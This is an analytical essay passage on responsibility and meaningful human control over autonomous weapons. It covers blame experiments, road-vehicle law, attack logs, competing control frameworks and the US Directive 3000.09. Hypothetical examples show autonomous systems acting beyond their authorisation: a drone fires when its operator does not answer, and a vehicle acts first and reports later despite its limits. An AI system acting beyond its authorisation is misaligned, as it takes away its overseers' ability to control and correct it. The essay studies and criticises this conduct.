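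Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that "responsibility gap" covers four problems. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame or the legal liability. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain what happened, even to themselves, because the system is too opaque. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. An active responsibility gap arises beforehand, when the people who design and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

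The farmer's case could involve any combination of these four gaps. Engineers might know exactly why the software scored the lorry as it did while the army keeps the answer secret, which would be only a public accountability gap. Or everyone might tell the family all they know, and nobody may have done anything wrong. Much of the argument between Sparrow and his critics concerns culpability, the hardest of the four to settle. Armies and governments can do a good deal about the other three by testing, keeping records, publishing findings and giving named people duties before the first flight.

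Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* traces much of this debate to an older dispute over how far attitudes such as resentment should shape theories of responsibility. In 2016, John Danaher predicted that robots would create "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone but nobody is a suitable target. He feared that they would pick a scapegoat, or that unsatisfied anger would erode trust in the law. Kraaijeveld replied in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019) that a desire for retribution cannot justify punishment where nobody is clearly to blame. He seems right, but people who want to punish someone may still do so, and the person nearest the machine is the easiest to find.

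### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complicated automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself with a back-up driver aboard. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

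Experiments have tested whether people generally assign blame this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about a car with two drivers, a main driver and a second who could override the first. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, both were at fault, but people blamed the machine less than the human.

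In Awad and colleagues' first study, with 786 people, a machine as main driver received 68 points of blame out of 100 when its back-up was another machine, but 57 when its back-up was a human. The human received about 17 points more than the machine for the same kind of failure. That gap fell to 11 points when 375 people read a realistic newspaper article instead, and to 2.6 in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles. The human received more blame in all three samples, but the last figure is probably the best guide to the general public. A gap that small seems weak support for the researchers' worry that juries will go too easy on car makers.

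*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger gap. Its 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly demanded that the driver take over. They held the driver more responsible than the manufacturer by 56 points out of 100, and more than the car by 65. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not reduce the blame to match. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had been choosing a podcast. The question covered legal as well as moral responsibility, so participants may have been partly reporting a rule they knew, that drivers must stay alert.

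*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect, in which people blame a human more when a manual mode exists, even if the human lacked the time or ability to use it. Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully self-driving car that swerved into traffic. Half were told that the car had a manual mode that its owner had not chosen. They condemned the owner more and the manufacturer less, but still considered the manufacturer more liable. In another, 454 Americans also blamed the owner more when there was a manual mode, even though the software was at least as safe as a human driver.

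The two sets of results are consistent. People mostly blame the maker when a car is supposed to drive itself completely, and the driver when the driver is supposed to supervise. This is a reason to be suspicious of a veto button on a weapon if the supervisor has too little time to use it. The button would save few lives, but after a wrongful attack it would give the public and perhaps a military board a reason to blame the supervisor instead of the designers. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that punishing such a person would be unjust, because a state that officially condemns someone as a wrongdoer has a duty to be right.

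Not every experiment finds a bias against humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, including military cases. Neither the humans nor the machines in the scenarios supervised the other, and participants blamed whoever had broken a norm. The crumple zone may therefore depend on the supervisor's role, which observers take as a promise to catch mistakes. If so, an army could reduce the unfairness by not calling people supervisors when they cannot supervise.

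### Robot pilots and their commanders

The driving experiments have no commander, so they cannot show how people blame those further up a chain of command. Kneer and Christen studied this by giving 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example. A general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human for half the participants and an autonomous system for the other half.

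People judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent a robot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average for the general and the pilot, whether human or robot, did not differ significantly between versions, so people seem to have shifted most of the blame they spared the robot to the general.

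Himmelreich would welcome the extra blame for the general. Sparrow expected people to baulk at calling a robot morally responsible, but participants rated the robot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, both overall and in the United States and Germany separately. Kneer and Christen also say that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. Their figures support this only in a limited sense. Participants blamed the general less for a robot's crime than they blamed a human pilot for his own, but more than they blamed the general when he sent the human pilot.

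Participants could assign responsibility only to the pilot and the general. They could not blame a programmer, a manufacturer or the government, or say that nobody was to blame. The story also described the machine as "fully capable of taking its own decisions", which invites people to treat it like a person. The experiment is decent evidence that commanders will not escape public blame by sending machines, but weaker evidence about how blame would spread in a real inquiry, where lawyers for the army and the manufacturer would suggest many others to blame. Kneer and Christen cite one contrary result, from *Hiding Behind Machines*, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

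Blame can also affect what operators do before an attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which a drone pilot had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A supervisor who expects more blame for cancelling a strike has a reason not to veto one. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) suggests that operators may also feel less responsible when they defer to automation, but presents this as a possibility for research to test.

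### What the public will accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI between January and March 2026. The survey asked how appropriate various uses were, but did not ask who should be held accountable for mistakes. The table gives average answers for five of the countries on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

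| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI finds and destroys enemy units by itself | Never without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |

The weapon that acts alone was the least popular use in every country, but only the British average fell below the midpoint. Americans agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions without human control (last column), yet they rated a weapon that does so slightly above neutral. The question's wording may partly explain this, since it described a *defence* system attacking enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention civilians.

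Survey respondents were most uneasy about systems in which no person makes the final decision, and more comfortable with software that only identifies targets or suggests attacks. Yet with such software, an approver who has only a label and a button is most likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's errors. The survey shows little sign of similar unease about people who make the final decision in name only.

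### Remote drivers and self-driving cars

Road law has had to deal with a similar division between remote drivers, supervisors and companies whose software drives. Britain and Germany both decide who has which duties before the vehicle moves.

In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended that a person who drives a car from a control room should normally face prosecution like any other driver. They would not be prosecuted for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. The company running the service would be responsible for its safety, and victims would receive compensation without having to prove fault.

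Self-driving cars come under a different British law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", with immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. The car can prompt the user to take over, but it must give enough warning, and the immunity lasts until the warning period ends. The company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result.

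Under this test, a car does not count as self-driving if its supervisor must be ready to take the wheel, and the supervisor counts as its driver. The Act removes one cause of the crumple zone, because a company cannot sell a car as self-driving and also rely on its user to catch every mistake.

A 2021 German law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to victims without proof of fault, and the manufacturer has separate duties. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial, and the remote driver has the duties of a driver.

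Applied to drone 4, the German scheme would name three responsible parties in advance: an approver who answers only for proposals they had the means to judge, an army unit that pays the farmer's family whatever the cause of the mistake, and a manufacturer that answers for the software. War makes each part harder. No insurer stands behind an army in combat, and the army may be the only one able to investigate. A road regulator can also treat every death as a failure, which is not possible with weapons designed to kill. But an army could still assign duties before use, since this needs no agreement from the enemy.

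### What a log can prove

German law also requires driverless vehicles to store evidence, including commands sent from outside and measures of the connection such as its delay. A similar record for the attack on the lorry might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Drone 7's software scores the vehicle 0.94 as a launcher |
| 10:14:05 | Computer shows the approver one picture, the label and the score |
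| 10:14:09 | Approver presses "approve" |
| 10:14:20 | Drone 7 takes a second picture, and the score falls to 0.41 |
| 10:14:38 | Drone 4 releases its missile |

A log can protect an operator as well as incriminate one. Without the log in this case, the obvious suspect would be the approver, who took four seconds to approve the strike that killed the man. The log shows that the software had better information 18 seconds before the missile was launched, but that nothing passed it to the approver or paused the attack. That points to the people who designed the system so that an approval stayed valid whatever the drones detected afterwards.

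Investigators cannot tell from the record what the approver was thinking. A four-second approval might mean carelessness or that eleven other proposals were waiting, so they would need to see the queue as well. The recordings from the Vincennes proved that the airliner was climbing while a crewman reported that it was descending, but not why he misread his console. Engineers can find out what produced the score of 0.94 by altering the picture and rerunning the same version of the software on it, if the army has kept both.

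Small technical faults can change who appears to be responsible. If drone 7's clock slipped back by 20 seconds between its two pictures, it took the second one at 10:14:40, after the missile had been fired, and most of the case against the designers fails. The drones therefore need synchronised clocks. Engineers can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry later invalidates every code after it. Someone who already holds a trusted copy of the codes can then detect tampering, but the codes cannot show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. If a drone crashes while the enemy is jamming its radio, its last entries may also be lost.

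The most useful entries for a criminal case may date from long before the attack. A record showing that a commander opened a test report warning about pipes and approved the flight an hour later would be far better evidence of recklessness than anything drone 4 recorded in the air. Such a record helps the farmer's family only if someone outside the army can read it, because an army that holds the only copy can release the four seconds and keep the second picture secret.

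## When is human control meaningful?

A person can authorise an attack without controlling it in any useful sense. The approver who pressed "approve" four seconds after seeing one small picture of the farmer's lorry was in the loop, and the log recorded the approval. But the approver lacked "meaningful human control", the usual name for control good enough that an attack counts as a person's own decision. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

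In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to work out the details. They start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who just presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target does not supply real control.

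In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Nearly everyone agrees that this person has no meaningful control. People disagree about what would make the control meaningful, such as a view of the target, more time, a way to stop the attack or a better-tested weapon.

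### How much does the person have to know?

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people use existing weapons and identified three components of meaningful control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

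A fighter pilot firing at an aircraft too far away to see depends on sensors and computers to find it, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider this ordinary kind of attack to be under meaningful human control, because the pilot combines the sensor readings with other knowledge to judge whether the attack is appropriate. They object to definitions that require "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. People have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

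An approver who sees only the word "launcher", a score and a button does not know enough to exercise meaningful control. The fighter pilot also depends on computers but has other information that could count against firing, while this approver has only the computer's conclusion. The arrangement is therefore close to the light bulb example, with a percentage added. An approver with live video, local knowledge and time to ask for another pass would probably meet the standard.

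Steering by hand does not guarantee meaningful control either. Suppose jamming reduces a drone pilot's video to a grey smudge on a road, and the pilot attacks because the smudge is about the size of a lorry. The pilot has delegated nothing to a machine, but cannot tell whether the attack is lawful. In that situation, the pilot can still exercise control by holding fire.

Roff and Moyes want predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user who understands the aim, the technology and the surroundings. A person must act while that understanding is current, there must be a way to intervene in time, and people must be accountable for the outcome. In the farmer's case, even an approver who had studied the first picture carefully would have lacked the means to intervene, because the system did not pass on the later fall in the software's score. Roff and Moyes accept that another system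 or process may intervene, so a drone that suspended its own attack when the score fell could have met that requirement.

Neither account specifies how much information is enough. An army that treats a 94 percent score as sufficient proof of a lawful target could say its approvers are well informed. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that the literature on meaningful control offers no scoring method with a threshold for comparing systems. Roff and Moyes acknowledge the difficulty and say that where to draw the line is partly a political choice.

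### How much does the person have to think?

Someone with plenty of information may still approve an attack by reflex. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) starts from the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that automatic thinking suppresses doubt, invents explanations and ignores missing evidence. An observer might mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or a man shooting at a wolf for an enemy fighter.

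Sharkey grades human control on five levels. The last column matches them to the arrangements for the twelve drones.

| Level | Division of work | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | Teleoperation with a good picture |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person deliberates | Central computer offering several targets |
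| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Central computer with one approver |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | On-board decision with a supervisor |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Central computer with no approver |

He also lists five necessary conditions. The commander or operator must fully understand the situation in the target area when starting a specific attack, be able to notice and react to later changes, be mentally engaged in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a quick way to suspend or abort it.

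Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by Cummings on software for directing Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who approved the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when its recommendations were wrong. This is good evidence that approval is risky, but not that it always fails. An approver might watch a vehicle for five minutes, send a second drone to look from the other side and reject a third of the computer's proposals. That approver seems to exercise more control than someone at level 2 who picks the top entry from a list within two seconds.

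The five conditions are therefore more useful than the levels, because they explain why the pilot with the smudged picture lacks meaningful control even though a person chose the target. They are also very strict. Horowitz and Scharre point out that nobody can call back a thrown rock, so requiring a way to abort an attack would rule out weapons as old as the sling. Sharkey's defenders could reply that a rock does not search for a target. The ability to abort matters more when a weapon may encounter people its user never considered.

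### Would different facts have changed the result?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more abstract but quite practical account, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is properly their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger outside recognises a good reason to help, but cannot act on it because the phobia keeps them in the house.

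Their first condition, "tracking", requires a weapon and the people around it to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For drone 7's vehicle, this means roughly:

- If the vehicle were a launcher and an attack on it were justified, the system would attack.
- If it were a farm lorry, or if a child were standing beside it, the system would hold fire.

A system can give the right answer in a test and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Software trained on pictures of launchers parked under trees could similarly learn to recognise the trees instead of the launchers.

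Tracking can also help interpret the results when an army tests its approvers with false targets. Suppose one approver accepts 98 of 100 real launchers and 95 of 100 false ones, while another accepts 90 of the real launchers and 15 of the false ones. The first approver's answer hardly depends on what the vehicle is, so replacing that person with a machine that always approved would change very little. The second approver makes a large difference. The test would not establish how large the difference must be for control to be meaningful, but it would reveal purely nominal approval.

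The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which nobody understands both. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume commanders will deal with them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

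Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so even a central computer that attacks without approval could meet it in principle. The computer would have to respond reliably to the morally important facts (the tracking condition), and someone would have to understand it well enough to answer for it. In 2018, the two agreed with critics that existing robots could not meet the tracking condition in an unpredictable environment.

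A weapon can also be under meaningful control and do something terrible. On an older view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack still controls it, because it does what the commander wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a competing view, on which a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to good reasons, and not merely to whatever motivates the person in charge. The older view seems better for weapons. A commander who deliberately sends drones to kill farmers should not be able to say that he lacked control because his reasons were bad.

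### Should the standard vary with the weapon?

A ship's automatic gun is a hard case for any uniform rule because its supervisor may have too little time to veto any single shot. Yet Horowitz and Scharre count such guns as under meaningful control, because people set the rules for firing, decide when to switch the gun on, and watch so that they can switch it off when conditions change. When Horowitz and Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries had supervised defences of this general kind.

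In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use Sharkey's levels to propose different requirements for different uses. Level 1 or 2 would be the default for every weapon. Countries could agree on exceptions as "if–then" rules, based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A simplified rule might be that *if* a gun defends a crewed ship against missiles in open water, *then* a supervisor with a veto is enough.

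They would also allow a person to approve a computer's choice of target (level 3) in some circumstances, such as an attack on a military objective that planners have already identified and mapped, or a search in a structured environment where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Learned behaviour, long searches and swarming would be reasons for stricter control. Attacks without human involvement after activation (level 5) would never qualify. The twelve drones are a swarm searching farmland near a village, so they would need level 1 or 2.

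Human control of the ship's gun can be meaningful because the captain's judgement stays valid for a while. If radar shows no aircraft within 100 kilometres when the captain switches the gun to automatic, an airliner flying at 250 metres a second would need 400 seconds, nearly seven minutes, to reach the ship. Provided the radar picture is complete and nothing can take off nearby, anything that arrives sooner at missile speed is very likely to be a missile. After those seven minutes, the captain has to check again. When drones fly over farmland, a farmer can walk 50 metres from a barn to a lorry in about 40 seconds, so a judgement made at launch soon stops being valid.

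Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defending occupied sites could be too broad. The software of a Patriot battery defending people at a busy air base mistook a friendly jet for a missile. A rule would need to cover other air traffic in the area as well as the intended target. Amoroso and Tamburrini address nominal control by adding duties on training and design, so that operators receive information they can understand and can see why the machine proposes an attack.

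The next table applies the five accounts to six cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the accounts, not judgements their creators have published.

| Case | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes | Sharkey | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperator with a clear picture | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Teleoperator with a poor picture who fires anyway | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Right level, but inadequate information |
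| Approver with a label, a score and a button | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the software is itself reliable and someone understands it | Fail over farmland |
| Approver with live video and enough time | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail over farmland; may pass for a mapped target |
| Supervised ship's gun firing at missiles in open water | Pass | Probably pass | Fail | Pass if the captain understands its limits | Pass as an agreed exception |
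| Drones choosing targets over farmland, with a veto | Probably fail | Fail if they move between attacks without a new order | Fail | Fail with unreliable software | Fail |

### Can design and planning supply the control?

Some experts think these accounts pay too much attention to the last person involved before a strike. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, imagines a drone that finds an enemy vehicle in a remote area. The vehicle will reach houses in 15 seconds, and the drone requests permission to fire. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding. The drone, having received no answer, fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

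Trabucco looks for human control in three stages: design and development, operational planning, and the engagement itself. She argues against asking only whether the operator had control, because developers set the limits of the drone's behaviour and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. The display also matters, because an operator may react differently to "95 percent likely to be an enemy" than to a one-in-twenty chance of hitting civilians. She does not claim that control at any one stage is enough, or that control at all three is necessarily meaningful.

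This approach lets designers test software on thousands of examples without the pressure of a battle, lawyers examine its rules, and planners keep a weapon out of towns altogether. The decision that most affected the outcome may also have come long before the button press, such as when someone chose the threshold that let a lorry full of pipes count as a launcher. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in emergencies, similarly says that people need not direct every movement, but should control the mission's purpose and limits and morally important classifications, intervene where feasible, and review the mission afterwards.

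But someone making a decision months earlier cannot weigh facts that do not yet exist. A designer can decide what launchers generally look like, and a planner can decide that an area is usually empty, but neither can decide whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or who is standing beside it at the time of the attack. In Trabucco's example, somebody also chose to let the drone proceed if the operator said nothing. That person may deserve much of the blame, but they removed the operator's decision rather than making it themselves.

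Trabucco objects that requiring a person to authorise each attack wastes the speed of an autonomous weapon. Losing that speed is a military disadvantage, but it does not show that people retain control without the authorisation. She also argues that accountability comes after an attack and does not affect the weapon's behaviour. Roff and Moyes have a good answer, which is that people design and use a system differently if they expect to be held accountable for it later.

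Roff and Moyes base their position on Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that people must make legal judgements about each attack, at the tactical level. A weapon may hit several objects within one attack, but may not start another without an order from a person. The law does not say exactly how long or widespread one attack can be, so this rule is imprecise. But without some limit, a commander could call a month of drone strikes across a province one attack and approve it once.

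The limit matters even for weapons with a simple target profile. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. A planner may know that no civilians are near the radars at launch, but the enemy can move one next to a school during the flight. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for much less time, but it found targets by itself within an area that a person had chosen, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. So in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

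People can control an attack through decisions made in advance if the facts behind those decisions are likely to remain true. A planner may properly select a missile launcher on an isolated military site as a target a week in advance if someone checks for changes before the strike, but cannot decide that early which cars on a road are legitimate targets.

### Does software only carry out human decisions?

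A 2018 essay on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog goes further than the argument about design and planning, claiming that autonomous control *is* human control because people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks. (The blog's essays do not represent the ICRC's position.) In this view, a commander who uses such a weapon is choosing between a live human decision and a process that people defined earlier, not between a human decision and a machine's.

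This argument is useful because it stops an army from blaming "the algorithm" for the decisions of the people who wrote, bought or switched on the program. Under the essay's standard, commanders may use an autonomous weapon only as far as they can show that it will follow their intentions and the law. In some cases, this may require substantial human involvement during the attack.

Proponents can also use the argument to answer part of the objection about timing. Programmers may write their rules months in advance, but the software applies them to current information. Given the rule "hold fire if a person is within 50 metres", the software responds to a farmer who arrived ten seconds ago. If the sensors are good, it may respond faster than a human approver would.

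That reply works for facts that the programmers anticipated and the sensors can detect. It fails if the farmer is hidden behind the lorry, or if the vehicle is an ambulance with unfamiliar markings. Some legal judgements also depend on the particular attack. Commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the advantage of destroying a launcher may be large in the morning but negligible after a ceasefire that afternoon. Programmers could set a fixed limit on civilian deaths in the software, but that would replace the judgement about each attack with a general policy.

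Writing a general rule is different from deciding a case under it. A parliament that outlaws murder has not found anybody guilty, and a programmer who defines what counts as a launcher has not decided that the vehicle drone 7 has detected is one.

A reader of the essay asked how people could still be in control once a machine had learned something its programmers did not anticipate. The published reply was that developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn and verify that its behaviour stayed within acceptable limits. It did not settle whether each important new behaviour would need another legal review. Freezing the software before use would prevent changes in the field, but it would not solve the husky problem. People wrote the training program, but none of them told the software to look for snow, and they may not know that it does.

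### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea of control altogether. They take the phrase from the earlier proposal for advance control directives but base their version on "mission command", a military practice in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risks, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. They would give machines a role similar to that of the subordinates.

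Critics of direct control argue that it suits war badly. An enemy can jam a system that depends on constant contact, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. Direct control also involves micromanagement, which armies try to avoid with people. Command, by contrast, has established ways of assigning authority and responsibility.

Hepworth and colleagues give a detailed fictional example in which a robotic vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. Its commander chooses one of three routes and tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's decision as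 proper initiative in pursuit of the commander's wishes.

Acting first and reporting later is probably right for a rescue vehicle. Waiting beside a fallen tree could kill the soldier being rescued, and the vehicle can turn round if the commander objects. But the same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander requires drones to request approval before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house. One finds a launcher 150 metres from a house and cannot reach headquarters. If it behaves like the rescue vehicle, it attacks and reports later, and the commander cannot undo the attack by refusing to approve it.

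Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between a commander and a machine is impossible, but think well-founded confidence in the machine can be enough. They also say that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to a system's use. The example of the programmers and commanders who each assume too much shows how people can make those decisions without any of them understanding the risk.

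Their criticism is fairest against accounts that require constant supervision. Roff and Moyes do not require it, and neither do Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Roff and Moyes note that command responsibility itself depends on a commander's "effective control" over subordinates. Changing the word would therefore not remove the need for control. The proposal contains useful ideas, such as having a machine repeat its orders and limits back to the commander before it leaves. A weapon would also have to keep to the commander's limits when the link fails.

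### Should a person decide each killing?

Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of whether meaningful human control would still be necessary if a weapon eventually followed the laws of war better than any soldier. On the first view, control is only a means of obeying the law, so such a weapon could be acceptable without it. On the second, control is a separate requirement, and the main argument for it is about dignity.

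Robert Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, argues that people must acknowledge one another as persons even in war. A soldier who decides to kill an enemy can at least recognise that a human life is at stake. If a machine selects the target, nobody makes that decision about that person, and Sparrow considers this deeply disrespectful. The Holy See similarly opposes machine control over life and death, however advanced the technology becomes. Jungherr and colleagues also distinguish the objection to delegating lethal judgement from worries about machine error.

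Susanne Burri, another philosopher, replies that a robot following its program does not disrespect its target, just as a lion does not disrespect its prey. This is right about the robot, but nobody sends a lion to hunt. A commander chooses to release a weapon that will kill whoever fits a description, so any disrespect is the commander's.

A more difficult objection is that many accepted ways of killing are just as impersonal. A gunner shelling a trench may know nothing about the soldiers in it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity but are not unique in this. She advised opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has several meanings. Sparrow's supporters can reply that the gunner at least chose to attack the people in that trench, while a drone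 that searches for targets may kill someone nobody had in mind. This difference is real but rather small if the gunner never learns who was there.

Critics can also point out that if machines made fewer mistakes than people, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. Defenders of the dignity argument may answer that some treatment is wrong even when it results in fewer deaths. Most people would say this about killing one healthy patient to supply organs for five others. The comparison is not exact, because civilians in a war are at risk whether a person or a machine decides, and they would presumably prefer the smaller risk. The dignity argument is stronger for people the weapon targets deliberately than for people it kills by accident.

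The ICRC blog essay suggests that, if the arguments for dignity are persuasive, it should be treated as a separate requirement and not as part of the meaning of control. That would make the disagreement clearer. A gun that attacks only uncrewed missiles would raise no dignity problem, even if its supervisor could not stop an individual shot. Dignity would still be a problem for a drone that selected soldiers with perfect accuracy, however well its commander understood it. Sparrow's argument would also offer little support to an army whose approvers spend a few seconds on each name, because they may authorise every killing without considering the person they are about to kill.

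## What do military rules and treaty talks require?

An army has to follow its own government's rules on autonomous weapons, even if it ignores theories of meaningful control. The most detailed public rules are American. The US defence department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive sets out how the armed forces must design and test such weapons and who has to approve them. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a definition in September 2026, and states will now spend two years drafting an agreement that may not be binding.

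### Three categories

The directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and not by how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, points out. It has three categories:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.
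- An *autonomous* weapon, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon can do the same, but its operator is able to step in and stop an attack.

The supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon, so adding a veto button does not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

The same weapon can belong to different categories depending on how it is used. Suppose a missile can recognise tanks. The US military calls it semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator fires it into an area to circle until it finds a tank itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a real example, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the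 company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

The phrase "specific target group" is harder to apply. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive is unclear about whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they may, the operator has in effect selected a description instead of a target, and software has to identify which tanks belonged to the original formation.

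### Who has to approve the weapon

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of the directive, those officials were the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. They have to check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask for further instructions. They also check that testers have planned for realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to interfere. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

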